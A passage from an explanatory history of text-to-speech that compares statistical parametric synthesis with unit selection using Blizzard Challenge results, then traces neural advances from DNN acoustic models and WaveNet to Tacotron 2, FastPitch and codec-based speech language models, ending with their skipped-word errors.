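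The vocoder's loss is the largest in the table, but it isn't necessarily the main fault of complete systems. The vocoder put a low limit on quality, and the models of the time fell well short of that limit. In *From HMMs to DNNs*, by Watts, Henter and colleagues, listeners rated every synthetic voice far below re-encoded natural speech, although all the voices used STRAIGHT and took their timing from real recordings. Replacing the decision trees with a neural network, which does not sort frames into separate groups, gained close to 10 points out of 100.

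All of these experiments were small, and most used a single speaker. In *Are we using enough listeners?*, Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter found that the significance of results in a mean opinion score test became stable only with more than 30 listeners. Airaksinen and colleagues had 16, and Watts and colleagues had 20. Their listeners compared versions of the same sentence side by side, which reveals smaller differences than rating one sample at a time, so the large gaps are probably reliable. The exact size of the gaps matters less, since it would have been different with another speaker or vocoder.

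### What the method offered in return

Tokuda's comparison with unit selection lists only one drawback of the statistical approach, its "buzzy or muffled" sound. The advantages it lists are smooth output, a small footprint, the ability to work from small databases and the flexibility to change the voice.

A voice's footprint is the storage it needs. A statistical model with 1,000 leaves for the envelope stores a mean and a variance for each of 40 coefficients and for each coefficient's two dynamic features. That makes 240,000 numbers, or about 1 megabyte, and pitch, noise and duration add more. A unit selection voice stores recordings instead. An hour of uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples per second takes about 115 megabytes, so a voice with 20 hours of recordings would take more than 2 gigabytes.

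Building a voice was also largely automatic and needed less hand correction and tuning than unit selection. Given recordings and transcripts, the software aligned the sounds, grew the trees and calculated the statistics. Statistical systems also coped better with poor recordings and gaps in the data. The averaging that muffled the speech probably helped, because a single bad recording has little influence on a mean over hundreds of frames. However, the speech did not sound natural even with plentiful, clean data, which Merritt and colleagues describe as an apparent ceiling.

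The speech was also easy to understand. In quiet conditions, the best systems were as intelligible as recordings of people, but synthetic speech remained much harder to follow than a real voice when there was background noise.

Unit selection had no real equivalent to these adjustable parameters. An engineer could raise the pitch by multiplying one value per frame, slow the voice by lengthening the states, or make it sound like a different person by shifting the resonances in the envelope. Tokuda's group mixed two speakers or two emotional styles by interpolating between their models, and trained a system on songs so that it could sing from a musical score. A statistical system also needed far less recorded speech from a new speaker if it started from a model of other people's speech and adjusted its means toward that speaker.

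## Which method sounded more natural in the Blizzard Challenge from 2005 to 2016?

When teams had many hours of one person's speech, the systems that joined recordings sounded most natural, but listeners wrote down the words of statistical voices more accurately. With an hour of speech or less, the best statistical systems sounded about as natural as any other system, and sometimes ranked first.

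Published accounts seem to disagree. King's 2014 review states that in every round, the system listeners rated most natural joined recorded speech. Zen and colleagues wrote in 2007 that listeners in the first two rounds preferred an HMM system and understood it better. Later teams with statistical systems reported matching or beating unit selection. In the original scores, the result depended on how much speech the teams had, which explains most of the disagreement.

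### An hour of speech

Black, Bennett and colleagues (2007), in *CMU Blizzard 2007*, agree with Zen and colleagues that listeners in the early rounds preferred consistent, intelligible speech to speech that sounded natural but often had errors. In 2005 the teams had roughly an hour of speech from each speaker, which some researchers objected was too little for unit selection.

In 2006, the organisers released about five hours of speech from one American man and asked each team to build two voices, one from all the recordings and one from ARCTIC, a subset of about an hour. Carnegie Mellon University had chosen the ARCTIC sentences to cover the sounds of English. Fourteen teams entered, and 240 listeners finished all the tests. *The Blizzard Challenge 2006* (Bennett and Black, 2006) reports the results separately for speech experts, volunteers and native speakers under 25. The table gives the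 range across these groups for the two leading systems.

| | Naturalness, 5 hours | Words wrong, 5 hours | Naturalness, 1 hour | Words wrong, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 4.4 to 4.7 | not tested | 4.6 to 4.8 | not tested |
| System C | 3.3 to 3.7 | 15 to 20% | 3.2 to 3.8 | 11 to 19% |
| System K | 3.5 to 3.7 | 13 to 25% | 3.1 to 3.3 | 29 to 32% |

With one hour of speech, system C came first on both measures in all three groups. No other system led on both measures with either set of recordings, so C was probably the HMM system that Zen and colleagues describe. If so, King's rule does not hold for the one-hour voices of 2006.

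With five hours of speech, the scores were much closer. The experts preferred K by almost 0.4 points, the volunteers preferred C by less than 0.1, and the young native speakers rated the two almost equally. Bennett and Black do not name a winner. C had been the easiest for every group to understand, but now the young native speakers made slightly fewer mistakes with K and with a third system.

Zen and colleagues add that even supporters of statistical synthesis thought the best examples of unit selection sounded better than the best statistical ones. An average score hides this because it also counts the bad examples. Suppose listeners give a unit selection voice 4 for eight sentences and 1 for two sentences with bad joins. Its average is 3.4, so a statistical voice that scores 3.5 every time would have a higher average, even though most of the unit selection sentences sounded better.

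### Fifteen hours of speech

The organisers responded to the complaint about data by supplying more. In 2007 they offered eight hours of speech from the same American, and sixteen teams entered. In 2008 they offered 15 hours from a British man, and teams again built a second voice from a one-hour subset. Eighteen teams entered the larger English task and sixteen the smaller one. In *The Blizzard Challenge 2008*, Karaiskos, King and colleagues (2008) used answers from 372 listeners for the 15-hour voices and 292 for the one-hour voices.

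They also entered two older systems as fixed points of comparison. The Festival benchmark was a conventional unit selection system that used the Multisyn engine. The HTS benchmark was an HMM system with the design that the HTS team had entered in 2005. These are the average naturalness scores for selected systems:

| System | 15 hours | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| A, human recordings | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| J | 4.1 | 3.8 |
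| S | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| K | 3.4 | not entered |
| B, Festival benchmark | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| V, new HTS system | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| C, HTS benchmark | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| T, another HMM system | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| N, lowest score | 2.0 | 1.9 |

With 15 hours of speech, J was significantly more natural than every other synthesiser and significantly less natural than the human recordings. V was significantly less natural than J, S and K, and level with Festival. With one hour, J, S and V shared first place, with no significant differences between them.

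The systems ranked differently on word error rate. Yamagishi, Zen and colleagues (2008), who built V, report in *The HTS-2008 System* that V and T had the lowest error rates with the smaller set of recordings, and that V, T and the HTS benchmark had the lowest with the larger set. None of these rates differed significantly from the rate for human speech. Listeners rated T more than two points below the human recordings for naturalness, but they wrote down its words about as accurately. *Statistical speech synthesis for the blizzard challenge 2008* (2008), by the team that built another HMM entry that year, also reports very good intelligibility and moderate naturalness for its system.

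King calls this a landmark finding because a statistical synthesiser was as intelligible as a person and more intelligible than all the unit selection systems. However, the nonsense sentences were hard to understand even when the human speaker read them, so the test can show that a synthesiser adds few errors, but not that it is exactly as intelligible as the speaker.

HMM voices also sounded less like the original speaker. With 15 hours of speech, system V was significantly less similar to him than eight other systems, including Festival. Yamagishi and colleagues call this one of the method's major shortcomings.

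Forty-two British students took the 15-hour test in a quiet laboratory and seemed to rate the three HMM systems lower than the other listeners did, though the organisers urge caution because the group was small. Almost half the people who completed the English test and described themselves were not native speakers, so a different mix of listeners might also have widened the gap between the methods.

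The 2008 round also included a Mandarin task, with 6.5 hours of speech from a woman in Beijing. The HTS benchmark, a plain HMM system, averaged 3.6 and was among the equally good leading systems, the highest of which averaged 3.7. The human recordings averaged 4.4. Fewer people took this test, so small differences were harder to detect, but the benchmark at least came close to first place with several hours of speech.

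### Why one system's score rose with less data

In 2008, V scored 3.1 with 15 hours of speech and 3.6 with one hour, probably because many of the other one-hour voices were worse. Separate groups of listeners gave the two scores, and they heard different competitors. Bennett and Black had seen the same effect in 2006, when listeners gave identical human recordings higher marks beside the one-hour voices than beside the five-hour voices.

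V also depended less on the shared recordings than its competitors did. The team trained an average voice on many speakers with American, Scottish and English accents, then adjusted it toward the target speaker. Training used 41 hours of speech for the larger voice and 27 hours for the smaller one, and about 26 of those hours came from other speakers in both cases. The "one hour" in V's results therefore counts only the target speaker's recordings.

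Two years later, the organisers tested systems on three amounts of speech: four hours from one British man, one hour from another, and the first 100 sentences of that hour, about six minutes. *The CSTR/EMIME HTS System for Blizzard Challenge 2010* (Yamagishi and Watts, 2010) describes how an improved HTS system performed. For the two smaller tasks, Yamagishi and Watts adapted a model of the first man's voice to the second. The table combines their results with those of 2008. The hybrid systems in it joined recorded pieces that a statistical model had helped to choose.

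| Speech from the target speaker | Year | Naturalness of the new HTS system |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 2008 | Behind three systems, level with Festival |
| 4 hours | 2010 | Behind three hybrid systems, level with Festival |
| 1 hour | 2008 | Joint first with J and S |
| 1 hour | 2010 | Second to one hybrid system, ahead of Festival |
| 6 minutes | 2010 | Joint first with one hybrid system |

Yamagishi and Watts's system competed with or outperformed the Festival benchmark, whose design dated from 2006, whatever the amount of data. They conclude that the same was true of unit selection in general, but three systems that joined recordings beat theirs when four hours of speech were available. King's rule therefore works well for the larger databases from 2007 onward, but poorly for small ones.

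A separate Spanish contest that followed the Blizzard design had a similar result. *TTS evaluation campaign with a common Spanish database*, by Sainz, Navas and colleagues, compares eight systems built from the same 105 minutes of one woman's speech. Seven systems joined recordings and one was statistical. The statistical system scored highest for naturalness, at 3.34, but not significantly higher than a concatenative system that smoothed its joins, at 3.20. The next system scored 2.91 and the human recordings 4.82. The 103 listeners apparently preferred smooth speech to joined recordings left unprocessed, at least when the database was too small to supply good joins.

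### Hybrid unit selection

King's explanation for the trade-off is that listeners prefer recorded sound to vocoded sound, even when the joins are audible. Statistical speech is easier to understand because the model can generate a sound that suits its context, while unit selection may have to use one from the wrong context. King notes that nobody had formally proved either part of this explanation. It did suggest combining the strengths of the two methods by letting a statistical model decide what each sound should be like and then finding recorded pieces that match.

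Suppose a system has to say the last word of "Is that your cat?" and its database has two recordings of the vowel. The first comes from the end of a statement, where the pitch had fallen to 90 Hz. The second comes from a stressed word in the middle of a sentence, at 170 Hz. A target cost that compares labels, as Multisyn's does, may favour the first because it is in the right position in the phrase. A statistical model that has learned from other questions might predict a pitch of about 165 Hz, so a hybrid system would pick the second recording, which is 5 Hz away rather than 75 Hz. These figures are invented, and a real system would also compare the spectral envelope and the joins.

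In Carnegie Mellon University's 2007 hybrid entry, for example, Black and colleagues first ran their statistical synthesiser on the text to predict the pitch and 25 spectral values every 5 milliseconds. They compared these predictions with the same measurements from the recordings, instead of sending the predictions to a vocoder. For each pair of neighbouring sounds, the software tried every recorded example, shifted it slightly earlier or later to find the best alignment, and kept the one with the smallest difference. It then overlapped the chosen pieces by 10 milliseconds on each side of a join and blended them.

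The team set the join cost to zero to test how well the predictions worked alone. To compensate, they compared an extra 30 milliseconds on each side of a piece, so that a good match would also tend to fit its surroundings. Team members preferred the hybrid 203 times and ordinary unit selection 108 times, with 49 ties. The hybrid's average score was 3.38, compared with 2.98 for ordinary unit selection. These judges had built the systems, and the same laboratory had already found that developers' own tests overstated improvements.

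Zen and colleagues had pointed out that the two methods were mathematically close. Both search for the sequence that fits its targets and changes smoothly. When an HMM system generates its curve, the stored averages for each value act like the target cost in unit selection, and the stored averages for the rate of change act like the join cost. Unit selection is limited to a finite set of recorded pieces, while an HMM system can generate any value.

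The most successful hybrid systems came from the University of Science and Technology of China and its spin-off iFlytek, which entered a series of them from 2007. These systems used the HMMs' own probabilities to score recorded pieces. King considers the entries strong evidence that the method kept the naturalness of unit selection and gained some of the clarity of statistical synthesis.

Microsoft Research Asia entered a similar system in 2010 under the name "trajectory tiling". The name comes from computer graphics, where software covers a movable wireframe figure with pieces of photographs. In speech, the statistical model provides the wireframe, which can take any shape, and the recordings provide the realistic surface.

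Other groups soon adopted the idea. The 2011 round used about 12,000 sentences recorded by "Nancy", a professional American speaker, according to the call for participation by King, Black and Tokuda (2011). *BUCEADOR hybrid TTS for blizzard challenge 2011* (2011) describes a Spanish consortium's entry that scored significantly above average for naturalness and similarity. The entry was about as intelligible as most other systems and did clearly better than the consortium's members had in earlier rounds.

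Skilled manual tuning still mattered after hybrids appeared. King suggests that a hand-tuned target cost could still beat a learned one, because an expert tunes by listening, whereas most learned costs measured only the acoustic similarity between sounds. They could therefore penalise differences that listeners don't hear and miss some that they do.

### Neural guidance in 2016

By 2012 the organisers were taking their recordings from audiobooks read by volunteers for the LibriVox website (King and Karaiskos, 2012, *The Blizzard Challenge 2012*). The 2016 round used about five hours of children's stories, read in a lively style by a British woman. Thirteen teams entered, and the organisers added three benchmarks and the human recordings.

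The Edinburgh entry, system Q, was a hybrid that used a neural network for prediction. Merritt, Ronanki and colleagues (2016), in *The CSTR entry to the Blizzard Challenge 2016*, split each predicted sound into four equal parts and described each part by the average and spread of its vocoder values. They described the recorded pieces in the same way and measured the distance between the two descriptions. The join cost and the search were much the same as in Multisyn.

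Q sounded more natural than all three benchmarks, and only one of the other twelve entries, system L, sounded more natural than Q. No system was significantly more similar to the original speaker than Q, which was significantly more similar than eleven others. Three of the other fifteen synthesisers were significantly more intelligible than Q, including a benchmark that had scored below it for naturalness. The naturalness and intelligibility results fit the older pattern, in which hybrids sounded natural but did not always match the most intelligible systems.

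Entrants were still using conventional methods in 2016. *The MaryTTS entry for the Blizzard Challenge 2016* (2016) describes a plain unit selection system developed over about 15 years. Its developers concluded from the results that the system was not obsolete, though it needed improvement.

### IVONA, Siri and Alexa

IVONA, one of the best classical unit selection systems, came from outside the research community. IVO Software, a little-known Polish company that Amazon later bought, entered it in the challenge in 2006, 2007 and 2009, with what King calls outstanding results. King concludes that newcomers could build excellent unit selection voices, and that doing so depended more on having the right engineers than on a new theory.

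Amazon's Alexa got its early voices through that purchase, and Apple's Siri got its own from the speech company Nuance. Nuance had a background in unit selection through its merger with ScanSoft, which had earlier bought Rhetorical Systems, the maker of rVoice. In the 2025 history, King lists the early Siri and Alexa voices as examples of hybrid unit selection. But IVONA's Blizzard entries had been classical systems, and King elsewhere describes the first assistant voices as "Unit Selection or Hybrid Unit Selection", so the exact role of statistical models in each product is unclear. Either way, both assistants played back joined pieces of human speech.

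The Blizzard results help explain why companies chose joined recordings. This method did best with many hours of studio recordings, which companies could afford, and they needed only a few voices. Voice assistants also mostly say ordinary sentences, for which the greater clarity of HMM systems mattered less.

### Method, skill and data

A team's skill could easily outweigh the difference between the two methods. In 2008, with 15 hours of speech, the scores of the Festival and HTS benchmarks differed by 0.4 points, but those of the best and worst entries differed by 2.1. Over the years, many unit selection teams did no better than Festival, and not all the teams that used the HTS toolkit beat the HTS benchmark.

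Teams also spent different amounts of time and manual labour preparing their data. Cabral, Saam and colleagues (2016), in *The ADAPT entry to the Blizzard Challenge 2016*, trained their HMM voice on only half the audiobooks, because that was the best-quality data they could prepare before the deadline. The Edinburgh team that year had an expert label some sentences as too expressive, trained software to find others like them, and removed 11.5% of the sentences. In the Spanish contest, three of the concatenative teams each spent 60 to 70 hours correcting labels, while the statistical team spent half an hour. The statistical system still had the lowest word error rate, at 3.5%, although three of its competitors were not significantly worse. This suggests that averaging does protect a voice from labelling mistakes.

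Even with shared recordings, the teams did not all use the same data. The rules let Yamagishi and colleagues use those 26 extra hours from other speakers, which their type of system could learn from. A conventional unit selection voice could not use them because it would switch between speakers. One could call this an unfair advantage or a merit of the method, but it affects what the one-hour comparison measures.

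Text analysis is the hardest factor to isolate because each team's front-end had its own dictionary and its own way of marking stress and pauses. The rules allowed teams to add missing words from the test sentences to their dictionaries, but the HTS team in 2008 lacked the staff to do it, and 2% of the words were missing. Adding them might have made the team's error rate even lower. The organisers once released hand-checked timings for the recordings to try to remove one source of variation, but these were of limited use because some teams used a different set of phonemes.

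The same trade-off recurred over many years, so differences in skill or text analysis are unlikely to have produced it by chance. This is convincing evidence of the trade-off's direction but much weaker evidence of its size, and it doesn't rule out a lasting difference between the teams that used each method. Most HMM teams relied on one shared toolkit, HTS, so an improvement to it spread to many entries at once, while unit selection teams kept more of their expertise to themselves.

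## What did neural networks change in speech synthesis?

In 2013, statistical voices still sounded muffled because of averaging and buzzy because of the parametric vocoder. Neural networks removed these faults over about ten years through four separate changes that people often treat as one.

| From about | Change | Earlier fault that it reduced |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Networks replaced decision trees but kept the parametric vocoder | Averaging across different contexts |
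| 2016 | Networks generated the waveform | Buzz and other losses in the vocoder |
| 2017 | Encoder-decoder models predicted a mel spectrogram directly from text | Mistakes that built up across separately made parts |
| 2020 | Generative models produced one possible reading of a sentence | Flat, over-smooth averages of many readings |

### Networks in place of decision trees

Researchers had already tried neural networks for speech synthesis in the 1990s. *Deep Learning in Speech Synthesis* (Zen, 2013) lists what had changed since then, including more layers, more data, more computing power and better training methods.

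*Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis Using Deep Neural Networks* (Zen, Senior and Schuster, 2013), from Google, replaced the decision trees in an HMM system with a neural network. For every 5-millisecond frame, the network took in a description of the text, such as the current phoneme, the number of words in the phrase and the frame's position within the phoneme. It output the frame's pitch, noise and envelope values. The vocoder and the formula that smooths the curves stayed the same.

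A decision tree divides the recordings among its leaves, and each leaf learns only from its own few hundred frames. In a neural network, every frame adjusts the same weights, so a pattern learned from one vowel can carry over to others.

Trees also handle combined conditions badly. Suppose that stressed syllables are high in statements and low in questions, and that unstressed syllables are the reverse. Sorting the frames by stress alone or by sentence type alone gives two groups that are each half high and half low. The software that grows the tree tests one question at a time, so neither question would appear useful, whereas a network can combine the two.

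The Google researchers trained both kinds of system on about 33,000 sentences spoken by one American woman and compared systems of similar size. For each pair of samples, five listeners recruited online said which they preferred.

| Network size | Preferred the HMM system | Preferred the network | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 256 units | 15.8% | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| 4 layers of 512 units | 16.1% | 27.2% | 56.8% |
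| 4 layers of 1,024 units | 12.7% | 36.6% | 50.7% |

Listeners clearly favoured the network at every size, although they expressed no preference in about half their answers. The two kinds of system differed in several ways, so the test did not show where the gain came from. Watts and colleagues later built a series of systems, changing one feature at a time. Replacing the trees accounted for the gain of almost 10 points out of 100 described earlier. Predicting a separate value for each frame, which lets the target change within an HMM state, added almost 10 more. Using one network for pitch, noise and envelope instead of three made no significant difference.

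The networks still averaged, because engineers trained them to minimize squared error. Suppose a speaker says a word at 200 Hz in half the recordings and at 120 Hz in the other half, and nothing in the text explains why. Predicting 200 Hz gives an average squared error of 3,200, while predicting 160 Hz gives 1,600. The network therefore learns to predict 160 Hz, a pitch the speaker never used. Zen and Senior identified this limitation in *Deep Mixture Density Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis* and tried an output layer that could represent several likely values at once.

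According to King, these systems had little or no commercial use, mainly because the vocoder still could not match the naturalness of joined recordings.

### Networks that generate the waveform

Van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, dispensed with the hand-designed vocoder. Their network generates the waveform one sample at a time and bases each sample on the ones before it:

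p(x) = ∏ₜ₌₁ᵀ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x is a waveform of T samples and xₜ is the sample at position t. The probability of the waveform is the product of the probabilities of its samples, each given all the earlier ones.

For each sample, the network calculates the probability of every possible value. The software draws one value at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the waveform, repeating this 16,000 times for each second of speech.

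Ordinary digital audio allows 65,536 values per sample, which would make this calculation unwieldy. The researchers reduced them to 256 with a formula that gives quiet sounds finer steps:

f(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256)

A sample at 1% of the maximum level maps to 0.23, so almost a quarter of the 256 steps cover the quietest 1% of the range. The researchers found that speech converted this way sounded very similar to the original.

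The random draw lets the system produce sounds such as the hiss of an "s". Each sample in the hiss is about as likely to be positive as negative, so a system that always chose the average would produce values near zero and be almost silent.

The network also needs to take in a long stretch of earlier audio, because a single cycle of a low voice lasts well over 100 samples. If each layer combined only neighbouring values, ten layers would cover just 11 samples. WaveNet uses dilated convolutions, which combine values at a distance that doubles from layer to layer. The first layer combines each sample with the one before it, the second combines results two places apart, and the third combines results four places apart. The number of samples covered also doubles with each layer, reaching 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds, after ten layers. WaveNet repeats this block of layers to extend the reach,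 which was 240 milliseconds in its TTS system.

This span is long enough for each sound to join smoothly to the next but too short to capture the intonation of a whole sentence. When WaveNet received only a description of the phonemes and their context, it sometimes stressed the wrong words. A separate model that supplied the pitch fixed this. Another model supplied the length of each sound, so the first WaveNet voices still depended on a traditional front-end and conventional predictions of pitch and duration.

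The researchers tested WaveNet against two of Google's own systems, a hybrid unit selection system and a statistical parametric system that used a neural network. All three used the same recordings of professional speakers, 24.6 hours in English and 34.8 hours in Mandarin. The table gives the mean opinion scores for naturalness.

| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 4.55 | 4.21 |
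| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Hybrid unit selection | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| Statistical parametric | 3.67 | 3.79 |

WaveNet was significantly more natural than either baseline in both English and Mandarin. It halved the gap between the best older system and human recordings in English, from 0.69 to 0.34, and cut it by more than two thirds in Mandarin. These scores are now dated and can be compared only with others from the same test.

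The first version of WaveNet was far too slow for commercial use because the network had to run once for every audio sample, in order. DeepMind acknowledged that this took a lot of computation but called it essential for realistic sound. WaveRNN later sped up synthesis by using a smaller network, and vocoders such as HiFi-GAN did so by generating many samples at once. Engineers typically trained these parallel vocoders against a second network that tried to tell generated waveforms from real ones.

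Researchers also found that one neural vocoder could serve many voices. *Towards achieving robust universal neural vocoding* (2019) describes a vocoder that an Amazon team trained on 74 speakers of 17 languages. The team converted recordings into mel spectrograms and back into sound, then asked listeners to rate the results beside the originals. With studio recordings, the vocoder's average score was 98% of the score for real speech, even for speakers who were not in the training data. In the experiment described earlier, re-encoding one reading with STRAIGHT had lowered its score by more than 30 points out of 100. The two tests used different speakers and listeners, but that cannot explain such a large difference.

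The Amazon vocoder did worse on sounds unlike its training data. Its score fell to 79% of the natural level for noisy recordings, 58% for recordings with both noise and echo, and 48% for grunts and shouts. Vocoders trained on a single speaker did even worse on all of these.

### From letters to spectrograms

The traditional front-end took expert knowledge to build. Engineers also trained the models for duration, pitch and envelope separately, so their errors could add up. Encoder-decoder models replaced most of this chain with one network trained on pairs of texts and recordings.

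Shen, Pang and colleagues built the best-known early example, Tacotron 2, at Google and described it in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (2017). Its encoder turns each letter of the text into a list of numbers that also reflects the letters around it. Its decoder produces the mel spectrogram one column at a time, one for every 12.5 milliseconds, using each column as an input for the next. A modified WaveNet then turns the spectrogram into sound. The system still needs a simple front end to spell out numbers.

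The decoder also has to determine which letters to speak at each moment, using a mechanism called attention. Attention assigns every letter a weight and passes the weighted average of the encoder's numbers to the decoder. For the word "cat", most of the weight might be on the "c" for the first few columns, then on the "a", then on the "t". The voice skips a word if the weight jumps ahead and repeats one if it moves back. Tacotron 2 keeps a running total of the weight each letter has received, which encourages steady forward movement.

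Shen and colleagues trained all their systems on 24.6 hours of one woman's speech. Online raters scored 100 sentences from each system, with at least eight raters per sentence.

| System | Mean opinion score |
|---|---|
| Human recordings | 4.58 |
| Tacotron 2 | 4.53 |
| WaveNet with a traditional front-end | 4.34 |
| Concatenative (joined recordings) | 4.17 |
| Original Tacotron | 4.00 |
| Statistical parametric | 3.49 |

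These scores are also history and comparable only with each other. Google's concatenative baseline had scored 3.86 in the WaveNet paper.

Tacotron 2's score was not significantly different from that of human recordings. However, raters who heard the two side by side slightly but significantly preferred the recordings, mainly because the system mispronounced some words. Shen and colleagues caution that their test sentences shared patterns and common words with the training data, which may have raised the scores. On 37 news headlines, Tacotron 2 scored 4.15 and the WaveNet system with a traditional front-end scored 4.14, so Tacotron 2's advantage over that system disappeared on unfamiliar text.

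Shen and colleagues also tested how much the waveform generator contributed. The original Tacotron had used Griffin-Lim, a signal-processing algorithm that estimates how the waves in a spectrogram line up. Their new model scored 3.94 with Griffin-Lim and 4.51 with WaveNet, using the same kind of spectrogram. That difference of 0.57 is three times the 0.19 difference between Tacotron 2 and the WaveNet system with a traditional front-end. Griffin-Lim is not a parametric vocoder like STRAIGHT, so the experiment does not measure exactly how much the older vocoder reduced naturalness, but it fits the view that most of the gain came from generating the waveform with a network.

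In *Where do the improvements come from in sequence-to-sequence neural TTS?*, Watts, Henter and colleagues removed the new parts of an encoder-decoder system one by one and had 24 native speakers rate the resulting speech. Feeding earlier output back into the decoder greatly improved quality. An encoder that learned from the text always did better than a traditional front-end. Attention brought no significant gain and failed altogether without the learned encoder.

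Other researchers replaced attention with a direct prediction of how long each sound lasts, as HMM systems had done. FastSpeech 2, from 2020, is the most widely used model of this kind. *FastPitch* (Łańcucki, 2020), a close relative, predicts how many spectrogram columns each letter will fill, repeats the numbers representing that letter once per column, and generates the whole spectrogram at once. If it predicted 6, 10 and 8 columns for the letters of "cat", the word would take up 24 columns. Since each letter gets its own columns, the system doesn't need attention, which could skip or repeat words.

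When a model generates every column of a spectrogram at once, no column can depend on the one before it, and plain versions of this design sounded worse as a result. Łańcucki thinks they blended different pronunciations of the same sound. FastPitch therefore predicts a pitch for each letter first, so that all the columns follow the same melody. FastSpeech 2 predicts a pitch for every column, as well as loudness. FastPitch scored 4.08 in a listening test and Tacotron 2 scored 3.95, a difference within the margin of error. FastPitch took 7 milliseconds to produce a typical spectrogram on a graphics processor, compared with 411 for Tacotron 2. Users could also raise or lower the pitch of single letters by hand, which restored some of the control that HMM systems had offered.

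Most entries to the 2021 Blizzard Challenge used Tacotron 2 or FastSpeech 2, usually with a vocoder such as HiFi-GAN.

### One reading instead of an average

Tacotron 2 still trained its spectrogram predictor on squared error, so its spectrograms were smoother than real ones. The neural vocoder could partly compensate for this, though it could not correct flat intonation. When Shen and colleagues trained WaveNet on the predicted spectrograms, it learned to produce detailed speech from them and the system scored 4.53, compared with 4.36 when they trained it on spectrograms of real recordings. They also tried a predictor that could represent a range of values, much as Zen and Senior had, but it was harder to train and sounded no better.

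Generative models learn the distribution of possible readings of a text and draw one from it. In the pitch example, such a model would produce the word at about 200 Hz or about 120 Hz, and hardly ever at 160 Hz. WaveNet already did this for individual audio samples. From 2020, systems such as Glow-TTS and Flowtron extended the method to the acoustic model.

Speech sampled randomly from hidden Markov models (HMMs) sounded "warbly" because those models treated related values, such as pitch and envelope, as unrelated. Newer models represent these relationships much better.

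Many neural speech synthesis systems generate speech much as a language model generates text. A text model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word, and these systems predict audio codes in the same way. The codes come from a neural audio codec, a pair of networks trained to compress recordings and rebuild them. Engineers originally developed these codecs to store and transmit sound.

The codec cuts speech into short frames, typically 25 to 100 per second, and describes each with entries from numbered lists called codebooks. The first codebook gives a rough description, and each later one corrects the error that remains. To encode the value 7.3, for example, the codec might start with a codebook that offers 0, 5 and 10. The closest is 5, which leaves 2.3. The second codebook offers −2, 0 and 2, so the codec picks 2, which leaves 0.3. The third offers −0.4, 0 and 0.4, so it picks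 0.4. The three entries add up to 7.4. Real codecs encode each frame as a long list of numbers instead of a single value, and usually use 8 to 12 codebooks.

To speak a sentence, the model starts with the text as context and predicts the first audio code. It adds that code to the context, predicts the next one, and continues until it predicts that the speech has ended. The codec's second network then turns the codes into sound. Each prediction depends on the earlier ones, so a sentence that starts with a rising, surprised melody tends to continue that way.

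The code sequences are long. King estimates that a five-second sentence takes 250 to 400 frames, or 2,000 to 3,200 codes with eight codebooks. Newer codecs shorten the sequences by using fewer frames or fewer codebooks.

Speech language models also need much more data. Parler, which King co-developed, and VALL-E, which copies a voice from a short sample, were each trained on about 50,000 hours of speech, roughly 2,000 times as much as Tacotron 2. That is too much to record in a studio, so developers collect podcasts, audiobooks and online videos, transcribe them with speech recognition software and automatically discard the worst parts. Some systems, such as Llasa and Spark-TTS, start from a model already trained on text, which may help with words like "bass" whose pronunciation depends on their meaning.

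Another family of generative models uses diffusion or flow methods, which came from image generation. These models, such as F5-TTS (2024), turn random noise into a spectrogram over many small steps. Developers often use a language model for the overall sequence and diffusion or flow for the fine detail.

King wrote in a 2025 survey that the most important current approach is a speech language model that drives an audio codec. Vocoders that start from a mel spectrogram still work very well but are becoming less popular. King expects developers to keep training large general models on collected speech and then refining them with a smaller amount of high-quality recordings.

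### Errors that older systems did not make

Unlike an HMM or unit selection voice, a generative voice varies between readings of the same text. This variation makes it more lifelike but is hard to limit. Parler sometimes drifted into a different voice even after its developers had fine-tuned it on one person's recordings. Models trained on online audio may also randomly reproduce background noise or poor microphone quality from their data.

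Older systems worked through the front-end's list of phonemes in order, so they could mispronounce or blur a word but did not skip or repeat words. Models that learn the alignment between text and sound sometimes do. Shen and colleagues checked 100 sentences from Tacotron 2 by hand. One had skipped words, none had repeated words, six had mispronunciations and 23 had unnatural stress or pitch. On the longest sentence, the system also failed to stop at the right point.

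Speech language models have the same difficulty with stopping. They may stop before the end of the text or add speech-like sounds after it. They may also say words that are not in the text, which King suspects they learn from inaccurate transcripts in the training data. In an extreme version of this in 2016, WaveNet produced smooth, realistic speech made of invented words when van den Oord and colleagues gave it no text.

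Simplified front-ends cause other mistakes. King reports that many recent research systems expand abbreviations and numbers with crude rules, or leave pronunciation entirely to the network, and so make "silly errors" that older software would not have made. Engineers also have no obvious way to correct a name the network mispronounces if it works without an explicit list of phonemes. Established commercial developers such as Microsoft still convert the text to phonemes first.

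Naturalness scores can easily miss these faults. If a system reads "You should not take this with alcohol" as "You should take this with alcohol", a listener may still find the speech perfectly natural. Unit selection usually failed audibly, with a bad join that warned the listener, but a generative model can leave out a word without any audible sign.

Skipped words matter most when speech carries safety information, such as medicine instructions, evacuation announcements or warnings to machine operators. Listeners who are blind or driving can't check what they hear against the text. If a service read out 10,000 instructions a day and skipped words in 1% of them, 100 people a day would hear an incomplete instruction. Tacotron 2 had one such failure in 100 sentences, but that sample is too small to establish a 1% rate. The true rate could be anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 5%.

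Random variation also makes testing harder. A system that always reads a message the same way needs only one check per message, but a generative system could read a warning correctly 50 times and drop a word on the next attempt. To be 95% confident that it fails on a given message less than once in 1,000 times, a tester would need about 3,000 readings without an error.

The usual safeguard is to transcribe the output with speech recognition software and generate the sentence again if the transcript differs from the text. King calls this standard but rarely reported, so published results may make some models look more reliable than they are without it. The check adds delay, and the software may accept a word that a person would mishear. For fixed announcements, an operator can instead generate the message once, have a person listen to it and store the recording. For messages that change with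 every call, a model with explicit durations and a pronunciation dictionary is more predictable, even if it sounds less lively.

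## When did artificial speech come to sound as natural as recordings?

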